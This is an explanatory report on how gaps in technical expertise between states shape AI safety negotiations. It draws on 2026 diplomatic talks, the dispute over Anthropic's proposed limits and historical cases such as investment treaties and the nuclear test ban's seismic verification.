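# Gaps in technical expertise between states negotiating AI safety agreements

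## Who has the expertise in AI safety talks, and who does not

Governments have begun to negotiate over the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), but they differ widely in their ability to judge what the others tell them. Any agreement would rest on technical claims, such as that a particular model cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon, or that a particular data centre is not training models larger than the parties allow. The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies that train the most capable models. Most other states have few people who could test such claims, and some have none.

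Suppose a country with no major AI company sends five diplomats and a lawyer to the talks. Another party gives them a 200-page test report as evidence that a new model is safe to release in their country, and a data centre's logs as proof that the operator is keeping to a limit on training. The delegates can read both documents, but they cannot tell whether the testers tried hard to find problems, whether the operator could have edited the logs, or what has been left out. They can refuse, sign on trust, or consult an outside expert, who may well work for one of the major AI companies.

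### The vocabulary, and two kinds of gap

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose models that match or surpass the most advanced systems in existence. A model can therefore be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next, so a treaty that listed today's frontier models by name would soon be out of date.

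An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model two hundred pieces of software with known flaws and count how many it breaks into, or set it to work in a simulated office and see whether it disobeys an instruction. The results are evidence about risk, as crash test results are for a car.

Compute means both the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation those chips perform. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Negotiators are interested in chips because they are physical objects that people can count, unlike software.

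In verification, one party (the prover) shows that it keeps a rule, and another (the verifier) checks. According to the United Nations University's description of the Scientific Advisory Board's brief, the Board considered audits by people, safeguards in software and hardware, and checks on the use of computing power, and rated the last among the most promising. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has stressed the need for some kind of verification, warning in September 2026 that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and uneven, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

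The delegation in the example faces both an information gap and an expertise gap, which are easy to confuse. An information gap is a difference in what the parties have seen. In this case, the developer holds test results that the delegates do not. An expertise gap is a difference in the ability to produce, understand or check technical claims, and it persists even when everyone has the same information. The developer could quickly close the information gap by sending the files, but the delegation would still have no one able to interpret them. A well-staffed national testing institute, by contrast, may have the expertise to judge a model within weeks but lack the company's permission to examine it.

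A lack of expertise and a lack of access make each other worse. People without expertise do not know which documents to ask for, and people without access to advanced models have little to practise on.

The expertise gap first matters during drafting, when the parties have to turn a phrase like "no dangerous training runs" into a number and a unit. If the limit is on computation, they must also decide whether it covers the computation developers use to refine a model after the main training, and whether it applies to a run that a company splits between data centres in three countries. A delegation that cannot see why these questions matter will accept whatever answer the other side has written into the draft.

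Once the agreement is in force, each party has to decide whether test reports, logs and inspectors' findings are good enough evidence of compliance. A state that suspects a breach must make its accusation in technical terms precise enough for others to assess, and must answer the technical defence. The accused state can also lack the expertise it needs. For example, a government that hosts a foreign company's data centre might have to answer for work there that its own officials cannot interpret.

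### How concentrated the technology is

The broadest recent figures, which cover 2025, are in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, which forty scientists and other experts from every region published in July 2026.

| | Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | Notable AI models produced |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 59 |
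| China | 15% | 35 |
| Rest of the world | 10% | 13 |

The table's first column counts known clusters by location, so it omits any that a government or company has kept secret. The second counts "notable" models, a looser category than "frontier". The thirteen from the rest of the world did not all rival the leading models, since the panel wrote elsewhere that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. If anything, the table overstates how close other countries are to the United States and China. China produced about a third of the notable models with 15% of the computing power, so chips are not a simple stand-in for capability.

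Private firms made 91% of the notable AI models. Company managers therefore make many decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and a government that wants to know how they decided has to ask them.

Technical expertise is harder to count than chips. The panel cited a figure from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The figure of 118 measures attendance, and the panel published it days before the UN convened all 193 of its members in Geneva to discuss AI. A state can gain a seat at a meeting fairly quickly, but recruiting people who can follow the argument takes years. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models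 or to participate meaningfully in governing them. This finding is a judgement, unlike the counts of chips and models, but governments that have tried to hire AI engineers on civil-service salaries would probably agree with it.

### Gaps between states, and between states and companies

The United States and China differ mostly in the information they have. Both have frontier labs, so both have engineers who could critically examine the other's test results. American clusters have five times as much computing power, which gives American engineers more practice at the largest scale, but a Chinese delegation does not need an outsider to explain an evaluation. Commercial and military secrecy prevent each side from seeing the other's data centres and unreleased models.

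Many other rich states cannot assess a frontier model, even though they have good universities and plenty of engineers. Expertise in one part of the technology does not carry over to another. The European company ASML has at least 80% of the world market for the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, but knowing how to build such a machine does not help a government predict what a model trained on those chips will do. Britain is better placed than most. The Chatham House commentary *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) credits it with a strong base in AI safety research and open channels to both the American and Chinese governments.

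Poorer states face the same difficulty with fewer people and less hardware. At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips used for AI, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Shared processors would help countries run tests, but countries would still need people who know which tests to run.

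Some of the relevant knowledge, though, is in poorer countries. The United Nations panel noted that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and gave the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that might use mobile-money services and local languages. A tester in California would probably not think to look for such a scam. A Kenyan or Tanzanian official may know more about harms of this kind than the other negotiators, and a developer's English-language test report may leave out what that official most needs to know.

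Every government has less technical expertise than the companies that develop AI. Developers largely design the methods others use to judge their models, and they set the risk thresholds above which they hold a model back. The law requires them to disclose some information, but beyond that, according to the panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel compared this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, for which independent assessment is standard.

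The American government still has this problem, even though the labs are on its own soil. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reports that American regulators were negotiating for pre-release access to models from Google, xAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 President Trump and a group of technology executives reached an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). When an American negotiator vouches for an American model, the assurance may therefore rest on the company's own tests, so a foreign delegation has reason to ask who ran them.

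### The talks as of December 2026

Several sets of talks are under way, but none has yet produced binding verification, meaning an obligation on a state or company to let somebody else check that it is keeping its promises.

The United States and China held the first session of their own bilateral dialogue in September 2026 (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). That month US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). After a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a further round of the dialogue in November (ABC News 2026, *China and the US agree*). They signed no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before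 the first AI crisis*). An incident channel is useful in a crisis, but each government decides what to report through it.

The United States and China used different names for the subject of their talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both announcements. The American text sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text uses "AI" in both places. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, but in most technical writing superintelligence means a system far beyond human ability. An official in a third country who had only the American text might therefore conclude that the channel covers machines that do not yet exist. The difference need not cause harm here, since both governments know what they mean, but in a treaty that sets limits, it could determine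 what those limits apply to.

When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even two states with all the expertise they needed would find the rule hard to check, because the evidence lies inside each side's military command.

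All 193 UN member states were invited to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second session is due in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The Geneva meeting led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing governance initiatives without creating a global regulator. Chatham House judged that it could not bind the United States or China and would most help other countries, by making their rules more compatible. Costa Rica suggested a modest version for 2027: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and evaluation methods that work in many languages. These measures would make a developer's documents easier for a small ministry to read, but would not require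 the developer to produce any.

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway have issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that, according to the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne, the UN summit in Barbados on 23 November heeded the call. Xinhua reported that Mottley said participants there had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

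Guterres made the most ambitious proposal at the close of the same summit, when he asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested they begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). According to the panel's finding, most of the governments he was addressing could not currently apply such methods themselves.

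Guterres will leave office before the deadline. His term ends on 31 December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His successor cannot abolish the Global Dialogue, which a General Assembly resolution established, but Chatham House warned that the UN could let it become a lower priority.

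## What an expertise gap does to a bargain

A government that cannot yet apply the common methods Guterres asked for must still bargain with governments that can. Researchers who studied earlier talks over the environment, investment, medicine and arms have found that the party with less expertise may sign terms it does not understand, refuse a sound deal because it suspects a trick, or win rules it lacks the means to use.

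Part of the problem is a shortage of people. In *Steps toward Enhanced Parity* (2003), Pamela Chasek and Lavanya Rajamani described environmental conferences where several working groups met at once and many developing countries had only one or two delegates, so those countries missed most of the meetings. Their delegates often lacked a national position too, because no ministry at home had the staff to write one. In *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* (2013), Diana Panke reported that in the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote, states with small missions and ministries took an active part in fewer negotiations, often because their capitals had sent no instructions.

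Panke also found that small states could overcome some of their disadvantage by concentrating on a few issues and sharing work through regional groups. Sharing work helps more with attending meetings than with filling gaps in expertise. If none of ten ministries has anyone who can interpret an AI evaluation, forming a group won't change that unless they pool their money to hire someone.

### Signing without understanding

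Bilateral investment treaties are the best-documented case of states signing agreements they did not understand. In these treaties, two states promise to protect each other's investors, and most of the treaties let a foreign company take the host government to international arbitration. Developing countries signed many of them in the 1990s, often treating them as friendly gestures during state visits.

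Lauge Poulsen's *Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy* (2015) describes Pakistan's response to a claim brought by a Swiss inspection company in 2001. The Attorney General had to look up what the arbitration body was. Officials could find no file on the negotiations and had to ask Switzerland for a copy of the treaty.

In *When the Claim Hits* (2013), Poulsen and Emma Aisbett tested whether Pakistan was typical. They found that developing countries often ignored the risks of these treaties until a company brought a claim against their own government. Claims against other countries had much less effect, although anyone could read about them. A government that had knowingly accepted the risk to attract investment should not have changed its behaviour so much after its own first claim. The treaties were short and public, so these governments had the information but lacked people who could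 explain what it meant.

Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) argue in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that governments without their own experts cannot negotiate confidently with the companies that supply frontier AI models. They add that these governments may in effect hand their lawmaking to foreign consultants or to the companies.

### Refusing a sound deal

In 2003, political and religious leaders in several northern Nigerian states stopped a polio vaccination campaign run by international agencies and the federal government. They said the vaccine might contain substances that cause infertility. Their suspicion went back at least to a meningitis epidemic in 1996, when the American company Pfizer tried an experimental antibiotic on sick children in the city of Kano. Families later said they had never consented.

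More testing did not settle the dispute over the polio vaccine. The federal government sent samples abroad and reported that the vaccine was safe, while a committee set up by the Kano state government reported traces of hormones. Parents and local officials could not judge whether the traces mattered, so each side believed its own laboratory. Kano resumed vaccination in July 2004 with vaccine from a manufacturer in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country whose assurances people there trusted. By then the virus had spread from northern Nigeria to countries that had been free of it. *Diplomacy and the Polio Immunization Boycott in Northern Nigeria* (Kaufmann and Feldbaum, 2009) traces how diplomats helped restart vaccination.

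Kano's leaders were bargaining with their own federal government and UN agencies, not with another state, but they faced the same problem a treaty delegation would. They could not check the assurance, and they had a reason to distrust the people giving it.

### Winning rules that cost too much to use

In 2003, developing countries won a change to the patent rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The change allowed a country with no drug industry to import cheap copies of a patented medicine from a country that had one. Over the next two decades, only Rwanda completed such a purchase. It bought HIV medicine from the Canadian company Apotex, which made its first shipment in 2008.

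Under the rule, the importing country had to notify the WTO of the quantity it needed, and the exporter had to obtain a licence for that quantity and give the pills distinctive marking or packaging. Countries also had other reasons not to use the rule, since Indian companies already sold cheap copies of many older medicines and some governments feared trade retaliation. But a health ministry with few patent lawyers had little reason to attempt the paperwork. Poor countries also seldom use their right to bring trade disputes at the WTO.

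An AI agreement could easily contain a right of this sort, such as allowing any party to request an inspection of a data centre if it submits technical grounds for suspicion. A state without people who can write those grounds would have the same legal right as the United States but almost no chance of using it.

### A gap inside one delegation

A powerful state can have the same problem when one part of its government withholds information from another. In 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which they bargained over nuclear missiles. John Newhouse recounts in *Cold Dawn* (1973) that Colonel General Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer on the Soviet delegation, took an American delegate aside. Ogarkov asked that the Americans not discuss what they knew of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, because such information was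 a matter for the military.

The Soviet diplomats were therefore negotiating over missiles that the Americans knew more about than they did. The officers had created a gap in information rather than expertise, though this was likely to lead to an expertise gap in time. The Soviet side did provide figures on its own forces in the later SALT II talks. According to Strobe Talbott's *Endgame* (1979), the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, told the Americans that they had just repealed four hundred years of Russian history.

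Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes today's equivalent as an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the officials with power are not the ones who know how to test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has the US government's largest group of people who can evaluate frontier models. It cannot license a model or stop a release, and it can test only the models that companies volunteer. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In China, several agencies share responsibility for AI safety, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risk.

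The two governments held an earlier AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, led by diplomats and White House staff. It did not continue after the American administration changed, which Asia Society attributes mainly to the lack of technical institutions behind it. A channel between two testing bodies with regular work would have been harder to drop than a meeting between generalists, though a new president might well have dropped the talks anyway.

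### Whether shared experts help states agree

When negotiators cannot judge technical claims, one remedy is to have experts from all sides judge them together. The political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of this idea in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). An epistemic community is a network of specialists, often from many countries, who share beliefs about what causes a problem, standards of evidence, and a general idea of what governments should do. Haas argued that uncertain governments turn to such specialists for advice, and that when several governments consult members of the same network, their policies converge.

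Haas's main case was pollution in the Mediterranean. Algeria at first saw environmental controls as a luxury for countries that had already industrialised. In the 1970s the UN Environment Programme gave marine laboratories around the sea equipment and training, and scientists from those laboratories later advised their governments. Haas found that Algeria and Egypt came to support the clean-up plan as these scientists gained influence at home. The programme had helped the weaker states develop their own experts, who could tell ministers whether the French and Italian scientists were right.

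Emanuel Adler made a similar claim about nuclear weapons in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). Around 1960, American strategists worked out that two nuclear powers might both be safer without missile defences, because a side that thinks it can block retaliation has less reason to hold back from striking first. Many Soviet leaders found this absurd. Premier Alexei Kosygin told the Americans in 1967 that defence was moral and attack was not. Adler traced how the argument reached Moscow, partly through meetings of scientists, before the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign, including the cost of competing with an American system, so Adler's case shows less clearly than Haas's that experts made the difference.

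Karen Litfin objected that this account makes experts look too neutral. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994) she studied the talks that led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which cut production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In the early 1980s the United States and its allies wanted to ban most aerosol sprays that used these chemicals, as the United States had already done at home. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity like the one it already had, which left its factories room to grow. Both sides had access to the same atmospheric science, and each proposed that the world adopt its own existing rule.

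Litfin also showed how much the choice of question mattered. Model predictions of how much ozone the world would lose by a given year were uncertain and sometimes reassuring. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency asked instead how much chlorine would accumulate in the atmosphere. Because the chemicals last for decades, emissions would have to fall by about 85% just to stop concentrations of the main ones from rising. Asking about chlorine made deep cuts look necessary, without anyone falsifying anything.

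Haas and Litfin disagree more about what experts contribute than about the facts. In Haas's case, Algerian scientists changed their government's position, and in Litfin's, officials steered a debate by framing it. Together the cases suggest that a weaker state gains most if its experts join early enough to help choose the questions. In an AI agreement, the equivalent is helping decide what the evaluations will measure, because a state that joins after the tests exist can only dispute the scores.

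### What a tester's report is worth

Most states will rely on somebody else's tests, so they need to know how much to trust them. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a state thinks another state is equally likely to be keeping or breaking an AI agreement. A tester examines the other state and reports "compliant" 95% of the time if that state is complying and 10% of the time if it is cheating.

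The tester is 9.5 times as likely to report "compliant" for a complying state as for a cheating one (95 divided by 10). After a "compliant" report, multiplying the starting odds by this likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. Even odds of 1 to 1 become 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90% (9.5 out of 10.5) that the state is complying.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the tester is captured, meaning that the state it examines controls its verdict through money, pressure or false data. A captured tester always reports "compliant". A complying state then gets a good report in the 20% of cases with capture plus 95% of the other 80%, which comes to 96%. A cheating state gets one in the same 20% plus 10% of the other 80%, which comes to 28%. The ratio drops to 96 divided by 28, or about 3.4, and the belief to 77%. The risk of capture hardly changes a complying state's chance of a good report,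 but it nearly triples a cheating state's chance.

A second tester can make up for the damage, but only if whatever corrupted the first would not also corrupt the second. If the two risks of capture are independent, the state can multiply the ratios, 3.4 by 3.4, to get nearly 12. But if both testers work from the same data, and there is a 20% chance that the data are false, a cheating state gets two good reports 20.8% of the time. In 20% of cases the false data mislead both testers, and in another 0.8% two honest tests both miss the violation.

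| Reports of "compliant" | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the state complies |
|---|---|---|
| One tester, no risk of capture | 9.5 | 90% |
| One tester, 20% risk of capture | 3.4 | 77% |
| Two testers, independent risks | 11.8 | 92% |
| Two testers, same possibly false data | 4.4 | 82% |
| Three testers, same possibly false data | 4.4 | 82% |
| Three testers, independent risks | 40.3 | 98% |

A third tester using the shared data adds nothing. Even a hundred perfect testers could not raise the belief above 83%, because a cheating state would still pass whenever the data were false. Independent sources therefore matter more than the number of reports. A report of a violation still keeps its full value, because a captured tester would never issue one.

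A state without experts also cannot tell whether 20% is the right figure. If it guesses 50%, one good report raises its belief only from 50% to 64%, and it may refuse a sound agreement. That is roughly what happened in Kano, where the Indonesian vaccine helped because it came from a source that local leaders did not think the others could control.

Capture of testers is a practical concern in AI. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed an American law that would make developers hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. The proposal included a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one, according to The Decoder. Assigning evaluators would reduce financial capture, but two assigned evaluators who saw only the files a developer gave them would still depend on the same source of information. The same is true of national institutes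 that jointly test a model through access that one company controls. Governments can also pressure their own testers. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports, according to Asia Society.

### Limits proposed by the leaders: the dispute of 2026

A proposal, like a test report, can come from a source with a stake in it. The companies that know most about frontier models are also the ones asking for limits on them, and others suspect them of protecting their lead through regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve it instead.

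In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. The government could also block training or releases. Amodei opposed a general pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

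David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that audits and embedded evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). In September he had argued for product liability instead of an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under product liability, a company pays for harm after it happens but doesn't need permission beforehand.

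Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies, so whether the charge holds depends on which companies the rules would cover. Anthropic's June proposal covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), according to Quartz (2026). The developer also had to have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development, so a startup below both thresholds would have been exempt.

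In October, after a draft bill that Anthropic had written leaked from Congress, Sacks asked in a post whether 10²⁵ operations was still the frontier and warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced part of the post. Sacks had a point, because more companies pass any fixed threshold as chips get cheaper. A legislature could deal with that by raising the threshold from time to time, if it had advisers who knew when to raise it.

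Advocates of AI safety reply that small models can be dangerous too. People can download some of them, alter them and remove their safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen noted. If that is right, exempting small developers makes the rules fairer to startups but less effective against the risk.

Anthropic has also accepted delays itself. It postponed the start of training its next model from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have no reason to slow itself down. But 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended for everyone, and outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, because only Anthropic knows what it would otherwise have done.

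Some of the suspicion comes from people who do not oppose regulation. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race would produce terrible outcomes but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Amodei has conceded part of the point, writing in November that his strategy of raising standards by example works better for a company that leads the field.

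Chinese commentators read the proposals as a way to protect the American lead. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for cooperation with China on safety and for continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that no company would actually slow down (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Anthropic's delay of about six weeks is weak evidence against that prediction.

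The Chinese reading has some basis, since Amodei openly wants the United States to stay ahead, but the limits may still be sound. A waiting period could reduce a real danger and also preserve the American lead, and a delegation that rejected it because of that lead would lose the reduction in danger.

Counting endorsements will not help a state without a frontier lab judge such a plan. On the day Amodei published his, the heads of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a global pact on human control. These companies are competitors, but all would gain from rules that kept newcomers out, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among parties with independent interests. Support from a startup that would bear the costs, or from a Chinese laboratory that gained nothing from American chip controls,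 would be better evidence. So would an answer from the state's own engineers to the question Sacks raised about 10²⁵ operations, which has more to do with arithmetic than with anyone's motives.

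## Joint expert groups and shared data: the nuclear test ban

A state that wants its own answer to a technical question can send a specialist to work on it with specialists from other states. Governments tried this twice over nuclear testing. In 1958 a conference of experts took seven weeks to agree on how to police a ban, but new data overturned its main estimate within months. Another group first met in 1976, worked for twenty years and designed much of the monitoring system now run from Vienna.

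By the mid-1950s, fallout from open-air nuclear tests had made a test ban a popular cause. Other countries could detect such tests fairly easily. But in September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, a test in Nevada equal to 1,700 tons of TNT and the first to keep all its radioactive products underground. The only sign that reached the outside was a tremor, which could be mistaken for an earthquake.

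### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Explosions and earthquakes both send out P-waves, pulses of pressure that travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. They reach distant seismic stations before any other wave. An explosion pushes rock outwards on every side, so the ground at every station first moves up. An earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slip past each other, which pushes rock towards some places and pulls it away from others, so the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others.

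One clear downward movement rules out an explosion. To find one, analysts need stations in several directions, and the signal at each must stand out from the constant trembling caused by wind, waves and traffic. Signals from small events are often too weak to do so.

The experts of 1958 accepted no other way to tell explosions from earthquakes, but seismologists later added several. An event deeper than anyone can drill must be an earthquake. Surface waves, which travel along the Earth's crust, are weaker from an explosion than from an earthquake with equally strong P-waves. According to the article *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, a simple explosion produces no Love waves, which are surface waves that shake the ground from side to side.

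Analysts estimate the size of a blast from its seismic magnitude, where each whole step means ground movement ten times as large. The estimate also depends on the type of ground, because a bomb in hard granite shakes distant stations much more than the same bomb in loose gravel.

### The Geneva conference of 1958

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The West sent one team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent its own delegation. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, Scoville wrote that the three smaller Eastern delegations presented papers the Soviets had apparently prepared and added nothing of substance. No neutral state took part.

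The two sides disagreed about what the meeting was for. Richards and Zavales (1996) note in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the US State Department sent only three fairly junior observers because Washington saw the talks as technical. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, and spent the first two days trying to get a promise that testing would stop if the experts succeeded.

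The experts soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. The size of the network depended on underground tests, and the bargaining over it went through three proposals:

- The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 control posts, with existing earthquake stations to help. Western experts objected that a station's staff could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires.
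- Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events as small as one kiloton would take about 650 stations, so that five of them got a clear first movement each time. The Soviet chief delegate, Yevgeni Fedorov, indicated that his government would not accept this.
- William Penney, who led the British, proposed 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. This network would identify 90% of events, but only from five kilotons upwards.

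Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's plan. It would have put 15 to 20 posts on Soviet soil, each with 30 or more staff. Each year, 20 to 100 events of five kilotons or more would still have had no clear explanation. The experts agreed that inspectors would need to visit the sites of these events, but they did not settle who could order a visit. The West wanted any suspicious event to trigger a visit, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with every member holding a veto.

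Scoville concluded that the Soviet Union did not intend to cheat. He had seen the Soviets give up positions when Western scientists produced better data, as three of them did by working overnight on records from more than 200 observations of nuclear tests.

### How new data undid the estimate

The five-kiloton estimate was based on a single underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. In October 1958 the United States set off eight more in a test series called Hardtack II, and two of them gave useful seismic data. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the Western team, told senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable.

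In January 1959 the American negotiator James Wadsworth told Tsarapkin that the agreed network would reach its 90% mark only at about 20 kilotons. One reason was that American scientists had lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. This small reduction meant that many more earthquakes resembled a bomb of a given size, because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones.

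Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as a five-kiloton blast. Richards and Zavales write that the real number was about zero. Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes occur and underestimated what a good network could detect.

The Soviets at first refused to discuss the new data, arguing that the Americans had used different instruments from those the experts had specified. Their later objections were better. They pointed out that fewer than thirty stations had been calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, and that the Americans had averaged in readings taken 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the blasts, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves. But the Soviet Union had not yet carried out an underground nuclear test, so its scientists could only criticise the American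 data.

Meanwhile Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had worked out how a cheating state might hide an underground test. A buried bomb normally crushes the rock around it, and the crushed zone sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is lower and the rock springs back unbroken. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. An American panel under Lloyd Berkner estimated that a cavity would probably make a bomb look about ten times smaller.

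Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the idea to a joint working group in late 1959. Bethe recalled that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". The Soviets accepted the theory but said that nobody had shown it would work. The group could not agree on a statement, so it published the Soviet, British and American views in separate annexes.

Later tests partly supported Latter's claim. In 1966 the United States set off a 380-ton nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than normal. But the United States had earlier spent over $3 million on a cavity for a much smaller test without starting to dig it. A country trying to do the same in secret would also have to hide the digging. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that opponents of a ban could stress the most favourable conditions for cheating, while supporters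 could stress the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught. Both sides' arguments included true technical claims.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests only above magnitude 4.75. The Soviets accepted this limit a month later, on condition that nobody tested below it for the time being. The table uses three formulas for magnitude from Richards and Zavales, where Y is the yield in kilotons.

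| Formula | Where it applies | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | The general rule Romney apparently used around 1959 | 19 kilotons |
| 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, as measured by 1981 | 10 kilotons |
| 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | The main Soviet test site, as measured by 1992 | 2.5 kilotons |

The limit would therefore have held the Soviet Union to bombs a quarter the size of those allowed in Nevada. Neither side knew this when they agreed to the limit. A limit on AI training could be as lopsided if the same amount of computation produced a much more capable model in one country than in another.

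The talks then narrowed to how many inspections each side would allow per year.

| Time | American request | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Daley argues that each of these numbers was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that no seismologist had produced them. The Soviets feared that inspectors would spy, and President Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which looked unlikely to approve a ban with few inspections.

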